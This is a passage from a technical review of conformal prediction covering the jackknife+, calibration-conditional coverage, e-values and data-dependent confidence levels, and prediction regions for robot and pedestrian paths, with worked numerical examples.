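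Moving cases from calibration to training reduces the first loss and increases the second. Lei and colleagues split the data in half by default but suggest a larger training share for complex models. They also considered splitting the data N times, computing each interval at the higher confidence level 1 − α/N, and keeping only the outcomes that lie in all N intervals. With ten splits and a target of 90%, each interval needs 99% confidence and so at least 99 calibration cases. This method reduces the randomness and keeps the guarantee, but they prove that, for stable models and large samples, the result is almost always wider than the interval from one split, so they recommend splitting once.

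### Leaving out one case at a time

The jackknife uses nearly all the data both to fit the model and to estimate its errors. For each case i, the user fits a model f₋ᵢ to the other n − 1 cases and records its error on the omitted case, Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|. The user then fits a model f to all n cases and, for a new input x, reports f(x) plus or minus a high quantile of these errors.

No model is tested on a case it trained on, but the jackknife has no coverage guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that f always trains on one more case than f₋ᵢ, so its error on the new case isn't quite comparable with the Rᵢ. This usually makes little difference, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, construct an algorithm that is always less accurate when trained on n cases than on n − 1, which reduces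 the jackknife's coverage to zero.

Their remedy, the jackknife+, replaces f(x) with the predictions of the leave-one-out models. The user computes f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ for every i. The interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the lower values to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the upper values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

For the four outcomes 1, 2, 4 and 5 from the previous section, with the mean as the model, the calculation is as follows.

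| Left out | Mean of the rest | Error | Mean − error | Mean + error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/3 | 8/3 | 1 | 19/3 |
| 2 | 10/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 14/3 |
| 4 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7/3 | 8/3 | −1/3 | 5 |

At 80% confidence, the jackknife+ interval runs from the smallest lower value, −1/3, to the largest upper value, 19/3. It took four fits and matches the full conformal region. The two methods always agree when the model is the mean, but they generally differ for other models. The ordinary jackknife gives a shorter interval, 3 ± 8/3, or 1/3 to 17/3.

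### Why the guarantee drops to 1 − 2α

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data and any algorithm that ignores the order of the cases. A user who asks for 90% is therefore guaranteed only 80%. The proof uses all n + 1 cases, including the new one with its true outcome. For each pair of cases, it compares the errors the model would make on the two if it were fitted to all the others. A case is called strange if its error is the larger in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons. If the jackknife+ interval misses the new outcome, the new case must be strange, because its error was larger than Rᵢ for at least that many old cases.

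How many cases can be strange? Each strange case fails to win at most α(n + 1) − 1 games. If there are s of them, they play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and every game leaves at least one player without a win. So

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1),

which gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be strange, so the new case is strange with probability below 2α.

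The factor of two arises because each pair of cases has its own model, so the results can form a cycle. With ten cases and α = 0.2, a case is strange if it has at least eight wins. If one model ranked all ten, only the top two could have that many. With a separate model for each pair, three cases A, B and C can each beat the other seven, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three then have eight wins, so the new case could be strange with probability 30% instead of 20%.

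Barber and colleagues also construct an example whose coverage approaches 1 − 2α as n grows, so the factor of 2 cannot be removed in general. A more conservative variant, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees 1 − α. Its interval runs from the lowest leave-one-out prediction minus the error quantile to the highest plus the same quantile, which is usually too wide.

The guarantee also improves if the model is stable, meaning that removing one case rarely changes a prediction by much. If the change is at most ε with probability at least 1 − ν, widening the jackknife+ interval by 2ε on each side gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. A K-nearest-neighbour model predicts the average outcome of the K most similar old cases, so removing a random case can change the prediction only if it is one of those K, which gives ε = 0 and ν = K/n. With five neighbours and a target of 90%, this bound exceeds the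 general guarantee of 80% only when n is above 8,000.

### Fewer fits, and coverage in practice

The jackknife+ needs n fits, one for each old case, however many new inputs there are. With 1,000 old cases, 500 new inputs and a grid of 100 trial outcomes, full conformal prediction needs 50,000 fits, the jackknife+ 1,000 and the split method one. The jackknife+ user must also keep all 1,000 models and apply each one to every new input. For least squares, *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) shows that one matrix calculation gives all the leave-one-out predictions, which avoids this work. In a random forest, the user can get the prediction without case i by ignoring every tree trained on that case.

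For other models, Barber and colleagues propose CV+, which divides the n cases into K groups and leaves out one group at a time. It needs only K fits, but each model trains on fewer cases, so the intervals are usually a little longer. The coverage guarantee is also slightly weaker, by at most √(2/n). With 1,000 cases in ten groups and a target of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 78.2%.

CV+ is closely related to Vovk's earlier cross-conformal prediction. In that method, the user compares the candidate outcome's error with each old case's error, using the model fitted without that case's group for both. The candidate stays in the region if enough old errors are at least as large. The region always lies inside the CV+ interval and may consist of several pieces. Barber and colleagues' bounds hold for it too.

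In experiments, the jackknife+ usually comes close to its target coverage. Barber and colleagues simulated 100 cases with 5 to 200 features, again using least squares and a target of 90%. Least squares is most unstable when there are about as many features as cases. At 100 features, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%, while the jackknife+ stayed near 90% with only slightly longer intervals. With more features than cases, full conformal prediction gave the whole real line as its region, because the model fits every trial outcome perfectly and all residuals are zero.

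"Predictive inference with the jackknife+" also reports tests on three real data sets: crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and medical care used by 33,005 people. Each test trained ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on 200 cases and was repeated 20 times. The jackknife and jackknife+ both had coverage very close to 90%. The split conformal intervals ranged from about as long as the jackknife+ intervals to much longer. A user with few cases and a complex model therefore has the most to gain from the extra fits that the jackknife+ requires.

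### The luck of the calibration draw

With continuous scores and independent draws, the split method's calibration-conditional coverage follows the Beta distribution described for the delivery firm. For 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, so the parameters are 901 and 100. Coverage then has a mean of about 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and 48% give less than the 90% requested.

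Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, used this distribution to work out how many calibration cases a user needs. Coverage within one percentage point of 90%, with 95% assurance, requires 3,448 cases, and coverage within half a point requires 13,821. Marques also gives the distribution of coverage in a finite batch of test cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, the observed coverage in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so a user can't judge a calibration set from such a small test.

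Some users want more than average coverage. They want at least 90% coverage from their own calibration set, with a failure probability δ of, say, 1%. A common way to get this uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. The user raises the quantile level by

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which is 0.048 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. An exact calculation instead takes the smallest rank k for which a Beta variable with parameters k and n + 1 − k is at least 0.9 with probability 99%. The table compares the two. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

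| Threshold | Rank among 1,000 scores | Average coverage | Extra interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 901 | 90.0% | none |
| Exact Beta | 922 | 92.1% | 7% |
| Hoeffding | 949 | 94.8% | 18% |

Both corrections give the same assurance, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's when a computer can find the exact rank. The difference is larger in small samples. For 99% assurance of 90% coverage, the exact method needs at least 44 calibration cases, while Hoeffding's correction needs more than 230.

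Some engineering papers call the corrected version "conditional" conformal prediction. In *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lee, Han and Chung (2026) use it to limit a car's acceleration according to how hard the car ahead might brake. They wanted the car to stay safe over ten time steps with a probability of at least 80%, for at least 85% of calibration sets. In 10,000 simulated trials, each with its own 10,000 calibration samples, 99.97% met the safety target with Hoeffding's correction and 52.23% without it. The correction raised the average braking bound from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s². An exact correction, which can be calculated because the simulated accelerations came from a known distribution, would have raised it to only about 1.64 m/s². "Conditional" here means conditional on the calibration set, not on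 the input, so the braking bound is the same whatever the speed or the distance between the cars.

### Which methods keep a promise for the data in hand

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) examines which other methods can give such a guarantee. The jackknife+ and full conformal prediction have no separate calibration set, so the relevant quantity for them is the coverage conditional on all the labelled cases.

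CV+ can make a promise, but only at about 1 − 2α. With K groups of m cases each, its error rate is at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases in ten groups, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 57%, which is useless. With 100,000 cases it falls to about 24%.

Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have no such guarantee that holds for every algorithm. The score constructed by Angelopoulos and colleagues rules it out for the full method, and Bian and Barber construct an algorithm that makes the jackknife+ fail in the same way. Their algorithm assigns each input a number and adds the numbers so that the total wraps around, like hours on a clock. The predictions depend on this total, so a single case can change them completely. The split method avoids this failure because its scores are independent once the model is fixed. In the jackknife+, each case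 helps to train the models that produce the other cases' errors, so an unlucky data set can make all the errors misleading at once.

No one would use such an algorithm, but milder instability occurs in ordinary models. Bian and Barber fitted ridge regression with a penalty close to zero to simulated data sets of 500 cases, using 200 data sets for each number of features. With 500 features, the full method and the jackknife+ had error rates well above the 10% target on many data sets. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, both stayed close to 10%. The split method stayed close to 10% in every setting, even with 250 features, where its model was unstable because it trained on 250 cases.

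Bian and Barber left open whether stability would be enough to restore training-conditional coverage. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that it is enough for both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, mostly for slightly widened intervals. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, extends the result for full conformal prediction to a wide class of scores. The main condition is that removing one training case changes the new case's score by an amount that tends to zero as n grows, and the scores must also not grow without limit. For nearly all training sets, any shortfall in the coverage of slightly widened regions then tends to zero. If the scores also have a bounded density, coverage converges to the target without widening.

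Stability also leaves little reason to use the full method. When the score is the error of a model that has not trained on the case, Amann proves that full conformal prediction, cross-conformal prediction with n groups, the jackknife+ and the ordinary jackknife all have the same coverage in large samples, conditional on the observed data. A user with a stable model and plenty of data can therefore choose the fastest of them. However, stability depends on the data's distribution as well as the algorithm, so a user who can't be sure of it gets a firmer guarantee from the split method.

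## Asking for a different confidence level: what must be recomputed and what loses its guarantee

The methods so far assume that the user has settled on a confidence level. A user who finds a 95% region too wide to act on and now wants 80% needs a new region, because the 80% interval can't be worked out from the two ends of the 95% interval. But the slowest steps, fitting the model and computing the scores, usually don't involve the level, so the common objection that the user must recompute everything is usually wrong.

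In split conformal prediction, α only determines which rank to look up in the sorted list of calibration errors. With 99 calibration trips, the delivery firm's 95% margin is the 95th smallest error and its 80% margin is the 80th smallest. The firm with nine trips has a margin of 4.0 minutes at 90%, 2.3 at 80% and 1.1 at 50%, all from the same list. The jackknife+ similarly takes different ranks from the stored lower and upper values. Changing the level requires repeating the calculation only if the user saved the intervals without the scores.

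### Nested regions from one p-value function

Full conformal prediction needs a new fit for each trial outcome, but not for each level. In the example with the outcomes 1, 2, 4 and 5, one calculation gave the p-value of every possible y, and with it these nested regions:

| Confidence level | Region |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 4 |
| 40% | 4/3 to 14/3 |
| 60% | 1 to 5 |
| 80% | −1/3 to 19/3 |
| 95% | all real numbers |

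A search by halving finds the ends of only one region, but its fits can be reused at other confidence levels. The search for the upper end of the 80% region tried 4.75 and 5.63, whose p-values are 3/5 and 2/5. The upper end of the 60% region must lie between these two values, so a new search can start with that interval.

Changing the confidence level requires refitting when the score or the calibration step depends on α. Some scores use quantile models trained for one level, and conditional conformal prediction solves a separate optimisation problem for each level. If each level has its own model, the regions may also not be nested, so an 80% region could contain outcomes that the 95% region excludes.

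### Predictive distributions

Some users want a full probability distribution for the outcome, for example to calculate the chance that a delivery will be late. A conformal predictive distribution is a distribution function whose values are conformal p-values. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) credits the idea to Vovk, Shen, Manokhin and Xie in 2017.

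The signed error can serve as the score here, but the absolute error can't, because its p-value rises and then falls as y increases, while a distribution function can never fall. Suppose the nine calibration trips had signed errors of −1.8, −1.1, −0.7, −0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 2.3 and 4.0 minutes, where a negative number means the trip was shorter than predicted. For a new trip with a prediction of 31 minutes, adding these errors gives nine durations from 29.2 to 35.0. They divide the line into ten stretches, and by the rank argument the true duration is equally likely to fall in any of them. The firm can therefore estimate a 20% chance that the trip takes longer than 33.3 minutes. The interval from 29.9 to 33.3 has 60% coverage, and the interval from 29.2 to 35.0 has 80%.

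The ranks don't determine how the probability is spread within a stretch. *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels* (2017) handles this with a random number τ between 0 and 1. When there are no ties, the distribution function is

Q(y) = (number of calibration errors below the error of y + τ)/(n + 1).

Q at the true duration is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the stated probabilities are exactly right on average.

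In the full version, the old errors also change with y, so the new case's signed error must also rise faster than each old one. This condition can fail for unusual inputs. In the earlier example of a line through the origin with a new input of 5, if the four old inputs were −1 instead of 1, each old signed error would rise faster than the new one, so Q would fall as y increases.

Nested regions alone contain less information than a distribution. With absolute errors, the firm's margin is 1.8 minutes at 70% and 2.3 at 80%. A tenth of the probability belongs between those margins, but the margins don't determine how it is split between late and early trips. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes that many distributions fit the same nested regions, and constructs one by mixing over confidence levels.

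### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Changing the confidence level usually takes little computation, but the coverage guarantee assumes that the user chose the level without looking at the data. A user who moves from 95% to 80% because the 95% region looked too wide violates that assumption.

Suppose the firm wants 90% confidence, where the margin is the largest of its nine errors, but will settle for 80% if that margin is more than 3 minutes. Suppose also that the trips are independent and that one in five misses its prediction by more than 3 minutes. All nine errors are then below 3 minutes for 13% of calibration sets, and the firm announces 90% only for these sets, whose trips were unusually easy to predict. The interval can cover the new trip only if its error is also below 3 minutes, which has probability 80%. If it is, the ten errors are exchangeable, and the new one is not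 the largest with probability 9/10. The coverage of the "90%" intervals is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Averaged over all firms, the gap in this example is small, with a stated level of 81.3% and actual coverage of 81.1%. The gap can be much larger when the user chooses a new level for each input. Suppose a worthless classifier gives each of two categories a random score. With a large calibration set, the two p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The user wants a single category, so for each case they report the highest confidence level at which only one remains, which is one minus the smaller p-value. The smaller p-value averages 1/3, so the user claims 67% confidence on average but is right only half the time. The confidence value that Shafer and Vovk attach to a single category is a level of this kind, so the 92% in the earlier example was not the probability that the category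 was right.

A user could keep the guarantee by choosing the level on one part of the data and calibrating on a separate part. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) consider this extra split in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* but do not pursue it. The split leaves fewer cases for training and calibration, and a level that gives one category per region on average may still give two for the next input.

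### Bounds that hold at every level at once

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla instead make the guarantee hold for all levels simultaneously. If the threshold is t, the coverage of the regions is F(t), the share of all future scores at or below t. The user doesn't know F, but can observe the share F̂(t) of calibration scores at or below t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the two can differ anywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ,

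F(t) ≥ F̂(t) − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for every t.

For each level, the user takes the smallest t at which the right-hand side is at least 1 − α. With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 0.1, the correction is 0.039. The 80% threshold is the 839th smallest score instead of the 801st, and the 95% threshold is the 989th instead of the 951st. Levels above about 96% have no finite threshold.

For 90% of calibration sets, coverage is then at least as high as stated at every level, so the user can look at the regions and pick any level. A sharper version of the inequality, due to Massart, replaces ln(2/δ) by ln(1/δ) if only the lower bound matters. The correction is then the same as Hoeffding's correction for one fixed level, so covering every level costs nothing extra compared with that method. (The exact Beta calculation for a single level is still less conservative.)

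Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also use a more complicated band, due to Dümbgen and Wellner, that is narrower at high confidence levels. In 100 simulations with 10,000 calibration cases each and δ = 0.1, they checked coverage at levels from 5% to 95%. Coverage reached the target at every level in 97 runs with the simple band and in 96 with the Dümbgen–Wellner band. With ordinary split conformal prediction, it did so in only 3 runs, because coverage for a given calibration set is often slightly below the target. On the aircraft-wing recordings, with 300 calibration cases, the Dümbgen–Wellner band gave shorter intervals at confidence levels of 75% and above, and the simple band gave shorter ones below that.

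They also classified photographs of clothing into ten categories. Once the requested confidence level fell to 87%, every conformal method returned a single category and matched the classifier's accuracy of 88.08%, so requesting a lower level had no further benefit for the user.

These bounds require independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. They also apply only when the level is chosen from the labelled data and then used for all new inputs. They can't extend to a level picked separately for each input, because with the worthless classifier that would give 67% stated confidence and 50% coverage even if the user knew F exactly.

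### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate y is the true outcome, so that all n + 1 cases are exchangeable. The usual choice in conformal prediction compares the candidate's score with the average of all the scores:

E(y) = s(Xₙ₊₁, y) / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + s(Xₙ₊₁, y))/(n + 1)].

The scores must be nonnegative. A large E(y) is evidence against y, and the region at level α contains every y with E(y) < 1/α.

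According to *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026), the earliest forms of conformal prediction used e-values under another name. P-values led more naturally to regions, so they replaced e-values. Vovk proposed the formula above in 2020, and several others later found it independently.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses this e-value to let the confidence level depend on the data.

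1. At the true outcome, E has an expected value of 1. To see this, divide each of the n + 1 scores by their average. The resulting ratios add up to n + 1, and by exchangeability they all have the same expected value, which must be 1. (If all the scores are zero, set E to 0, which can only lower the expected value.)
2. Let α̃ be the level the user picks, by any rule. If the region misses the true outcome, then E ≥ 1/α̃. If it doesn't miss, E is still at least 0. So in every case the quantity "1/α̃ if the region misses, 0 if it doesn't" is at most E, and its expected value is at most 1.

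In symbols,

𝔼[ 1{Yₙ₊₁ ∉ C(Xₙ₊₁)} / α̃ ] ≤ 1.

If α̃ is constant, this is the ordinary marginal guarantee. Otherwise it limits a weighted count of errors, in which a miss at 99% confidence counts as 100 and a miss at 80% counts as 5. The average count per prediction, taken over calibration sets, new cases and chosen levels together, is at most 1. The second step holds however the user chose α̃, so the choice may depend on the calibration set, the new input and the size of the regions.

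Ordinary p-values don't satisfy this bound. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, gives the example of an analyst who claims a level of 1% if the p-value is at most 0.01 and a level of 5% otherwise. If the hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, the analyst falsely rejects at the 1% level with probability 0.01 and at the 5% level with probability 0.04. Each error counts as 100 at the 1% level and 20 at the 5% level, so the average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8.

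### What the weighted average allows

The bound does not imply that regions labelled 99% are right 99% of the time. If a user picks 99% for one prediction in a hundred, every one of those regions could miss. Those misses would add 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the average, which is within the bound if all the other regions are right. A stricter requirement is that each stated level be correct separately. Koning shows that no useful test can meet this requirement for every possible way of choosing the level.

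Nor does the bound imply that overall coverage is at least one minus the average level. Suppose 60% of regions have α̃ = 0.01 and never miss, while 40% have α̃ = 0.5 and always miss. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the bound holds. But 40% of the regions miss, while the average level is only about 21%. Gauthier and colleagues do use the simpler statement,

coverage ≥ 1 − 𝔼[α̃],

but as an approximation. They replace the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages, which is accurate if α̃ varies little.

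### What e-values cost

The nine calibration errors add up to 13.0 minutes, so a score s stays in the region if 10s/(13 + s) < 1/α. This gives a margin of 13/(10α − 1) minutes.

| Confidence level | Ordinary margin (minutes) | E-value margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 13 |
| 90% | 4.0 | infinite |

At 80%, the margin is more than five times as wide. At 90%, there is no finite region, because E(y) stays below n + 1 = 10 however bad the candidate is.

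More data removes only part of this extra width, because in large samples the margin approaches the average absolute error divided by α. With 999 calibration cases and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the 80% margin is about 4.0σ instead of 1.28σ, and the 95% margin is about 16σ instead of 1.96σ. The margins are this wide because the region relies on Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst distribution an e-value could have.

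Koning proves that a p-value p allows any choice of level exactly when 𝔼[1/p] ≤ 1, that is, when 1/p is an e-value, so no other kind of p-value avoids the problem. The proof above gives one direction. For the other, a user who always sets the level equal to p rejects every time, so the average weighted count is 𝔼[1/p], which must be at most 1. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, similarly show that the rules that cannot be improved on must use e-values.

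The user can choose a better e-value, however. With nine calibration cases and no ties, the conformal p-value of the true outcome is equally likely to be 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 1, so 𝔼[1/p] = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, and dividing 1/p by 2.93 gives a valid e-value. This reduces the firm's 70% margin from 6.5 minutes to 4.0, but gives no finite region at 80%. With 999 cases the divisor is 7.49, so an 80% region that allows any choice of level is an ordinary region at about 97.3%. For normal errors its margin is about 2.2σ, roughly half that of the score ratio. At 95% the margin is about 2.7σ, compared with 16σ for the score ratio.

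### Fixing the size of the region

This trade-off may be worthwhile if a region is only useful when it is small. A doctor, for example, may have time to follow up three diagnoses but not seven. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) lets the user set a maximum number of categories and then finds the smallest α̃ at which the region stays within that maximum.

Suppose the score is minus the logarithm of the category's predicted probability, and the average score over a large calibration set is 0.25. For a new photograph, the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "cat", 0.08 to "dog" and 0.02 to "fox". The scores are 0.11, 2.53 and 3.91, and dividing them by the average gives e-values of about 0.4, 10.1 and 15.6. To keep only one category, the user sets 1/α̃ to 10.1, which gives "cat" at about 90% confidence. If the user allows two categories, the region is "cat" and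 "dog" at about 94% confidence.

Koning and van Meer suggest reporting the e-values themselves instead of a region. The reader then sees that the evidence excludes "dog" at a level of about 10% and "fox" at about 6%, and nobody has to choose one level for all the categories.

To estimate the average level 𝔼[α̃], *Backward Conformal Prediction* treats each calibration case in turn as if it were new, computes its level from the others, and averages the results. Under certain conditions on the scores and the size rule, the error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n, but the paper's explicit bound on the error is too loose to use. If the largest possible score is ten times the smallest and there are 5,000 calibration cases, the bound at 95% assurance is about 5.7, even though the error can't exceed 1. In practice, then, the coverage level is only approximate, and the reported figure is an estimate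 of it.

An appendix avoids the approximation. In large samples, the probability of a miss is at most

√𝔼[α̃²] × √𝔼[S²]/𝔼[S],

where S is the score of a random case. If scores vary as much as the firm's nine errors do, the second factor is about 1.25, so even a constant level of 10% gives a bound of 12.5%.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was right 91.1% of the time. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration cases, limited prediction sets to one, two or three categories, and repeated each combination 200 times. Actual coverage was always higher than one minus the average level, and the estimates of that level became more accurate with more calibration data. The same held when the maximum size varied from one to three, depending on how mixed the categories of similar photographs were.

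They also used records of 569 breast tumours, each benign or malignant. Ordinary conformal regions at 98% confidence contained both diagnoses in 33 of 200 runs and neither diagnosis in one run. When the ordinary method's level was set to the average α̃, its regions still contained both diagnoses in four runs. The new method never returned more than one diagnosis.

When the maximum size is fixed, though, there is a simpler way to find the coverage. A region limited to one category is normally just the classifier's best guess, so its coverage is the classifier's accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the user can estimate this by counting how often the best guess is right on the calibration set. The e-value adds a separate level for each case, and it matters more when the maximum size depends on the data.

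*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to new inputs that are distributed differently from the calibration inputs. It weights the scores, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for ordinary conformal prediction. As in their work, the exact result requires knowing the true weights.

### Training a rule that picks the level

A strict limit on size can force a very low confidence level for a difficult case. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, instead train a small neural network to choose the level. Its inputs are the sum of the calibration scores and the new case's score for each category. Training minimises the average of

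size of the region + λα̃,

so a larger λ leads to higher confidence and larger regions. The training examples come from the calibration set, with each case in turn playing the part of the new one. Reusing the calibration cases would normally break the guarantee, but the e-value bound holds for any way of choosing α̃.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration cases. The comparison methods used one fixed level, equal to the network's average level on the test cases. The table gives the number of categories per region, averaged over five calibration sets with 100 test cases each.

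| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, level chosen by the network | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| E-values, fixed level | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, fixed level | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Varying the level made the e-value regions smaller, most clearly at λ = 50. At λ = 5 the gain was only 0.05 categories, while the averages varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.10 or more. Ordinary regions were smaller still in every column. (Averages below 1 mean that some of them were empty.)

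The user can also search for the λ that gives a desired average region size. In one example with a target of two categories, the search gave λ = 65, and the regions for 100 test cases contained 2.07 categories on average.

Ordinary conformal prediction has no way to choose a level after seeing the data, so it had to use the network's level. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a user with records from earlier prediction tasks can use them to work out a suitable level. Ordinary conformal prediction at that level may then be the better choice.

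## Predicting the path of a moving object: why regions come out larger than needed

A conformal region is conservative if its coverage is higher than the user asked for, or if it is larger than the region another valid method would give for the same data. The upper bound on coverage limits only the excess coverage, so a region can cover exactly 90% of outcomes and still be twice as large as necessary.

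When each case has one score, excess coverage comes from rounding and matters only when the calibration set is small. The delivery firm has only nine errors to calibrate with, so it gets the same 4.0-minute margin and 90% coverage whether it asks for 85% or 90%.

The excess can be much larger when a prediction has many parts and the user calibrates each part separately, as in planning a robot's route around moving people.

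### Calibrating each step of a path separately

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for getting a robot to its goal without hitting pedestrians. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions at each of the next T time steps from their recent movements. Conformal prediction puts a circle around each predicted position, and the planner looks for a route that stays outside the circles. The guarantee has to cover the whole path, because a collision could happen if a pedestrian is outside the predicted circle at even one time step.

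Positions along one path are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, but whole paths are exchangeable if they come independently from the same conditions. Each calibration case is therefore a complete path. For each time step, Lindemann and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and true positions in every calibration path, and set the circle's radius from those errors. They then combined the steps with the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the T circles misses the true position with probability at most α/T, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most α.

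To cover all 20 steps with 95% confidence, each step needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/20 = 99.75%. A finite circle then requires at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration trajectories, compared with 19 for a single 95% region. Lindemann and colleagues had 2,000, so each radius was the fifth-largest error, whereas an ordinary 95% threshold would have been the 100th-largest. In the test, 498 of 500 trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside their circles at every step.

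Coverage was so high because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is usually still off the predicted path several steps later. If misses at the 20 steps were independent, coverage would be 0.9975²⁰ = 95.1%, barely above the 95% that the union bound guarantees. If the same trajectories missed at every step, coverage would be 99.75%.

The method also needs a lot of data for long paths. In a simulated driving test, a car had 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps, to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. With only 1,500 calibration trajectories, Lindemann and colleagues divided the error rate by 30 instead of 60. The union bound then guarantees 95% coverage over 30 steps but only 90% over 60. They also used the smallest radius they found for each look-ahead time, which weakens the guarantee further. The planner still could not find a route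 for the full 30 seconds in advance, so it planned five seconds ahead and updated the plan every half-second. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs.

### One score for the whole path

A single score for each trajectory avoids the union bound. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, used the largest weighted error,

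max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and w_t is a positive weight. The user takes one threshold q from these scores at the full level 1 − α, and the circle at step t has radius q/w_t. The path stays inside all its circles exactly when its score is at most q. The rank proof therefore applies to the whole path, and so does the upper bound on coverage.

Suppose there are two time steps and nine calibration trajectories, and the user wants 80% coverage of the whole path. Errors at step 2 are typically twice as large as at step 1, so the user decided beforehand to halve the step 2 errors. The errors below are in metres.

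| Trajectory | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The union bound requires 90% confidence at each step, so the radii are the largest errors in each column, 0.9 and 2.0 metres. With the single score, the eighth-smallest value in the last column, 0.50, is enough, and it gives radii of 0.5 and 1.0 metres. Trajectory 9 has the largest error at both steps, but the union bound counts its misses twice.

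The weights determine how the circles grow along the path. Equal weights would give every circle the same radius. Errors usually grow with time, so a radius large enough for the last steps would be too large for the first ones. Cleaveland and colleagues chose the weights, which had to add up to 1, to make the threshold as small as possible. They did this on a separate set of trajectories to keep the coverage guarantee. In one run with pedestrians, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the twentieth, so the last circle's radius was about 18 times that of the first.

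Cleaveland and colleagues compared the single score with the union bound at a 95% target, using the same predictor for both and 100 random splits of the data. For pedestrians over 20 steps, average coverage was 95.6% with the single score and 99.45% with the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the averages were 95.3% and 99.3%. The single score also gave smaller regions in both tests, especially for pedestrians. They attribute the larger reduction for pedestrians to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which puts the 99.75% threshold much further above the 95% one.

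Part of the excess in the pedestrian test came from rounding. With roughly 600 calibration trajectories, 99.75% confidence requires setting each step's radius to the largest calibration error at that step, which lowers the actual error rate per step from 0.25% to about 0.16%. Over 20 steps, these rates add up to about 3.2%, but only 0.55% of trajectories left their circles, so those that did must have been outside at about six steps on average.

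### What the shorter band leaves out

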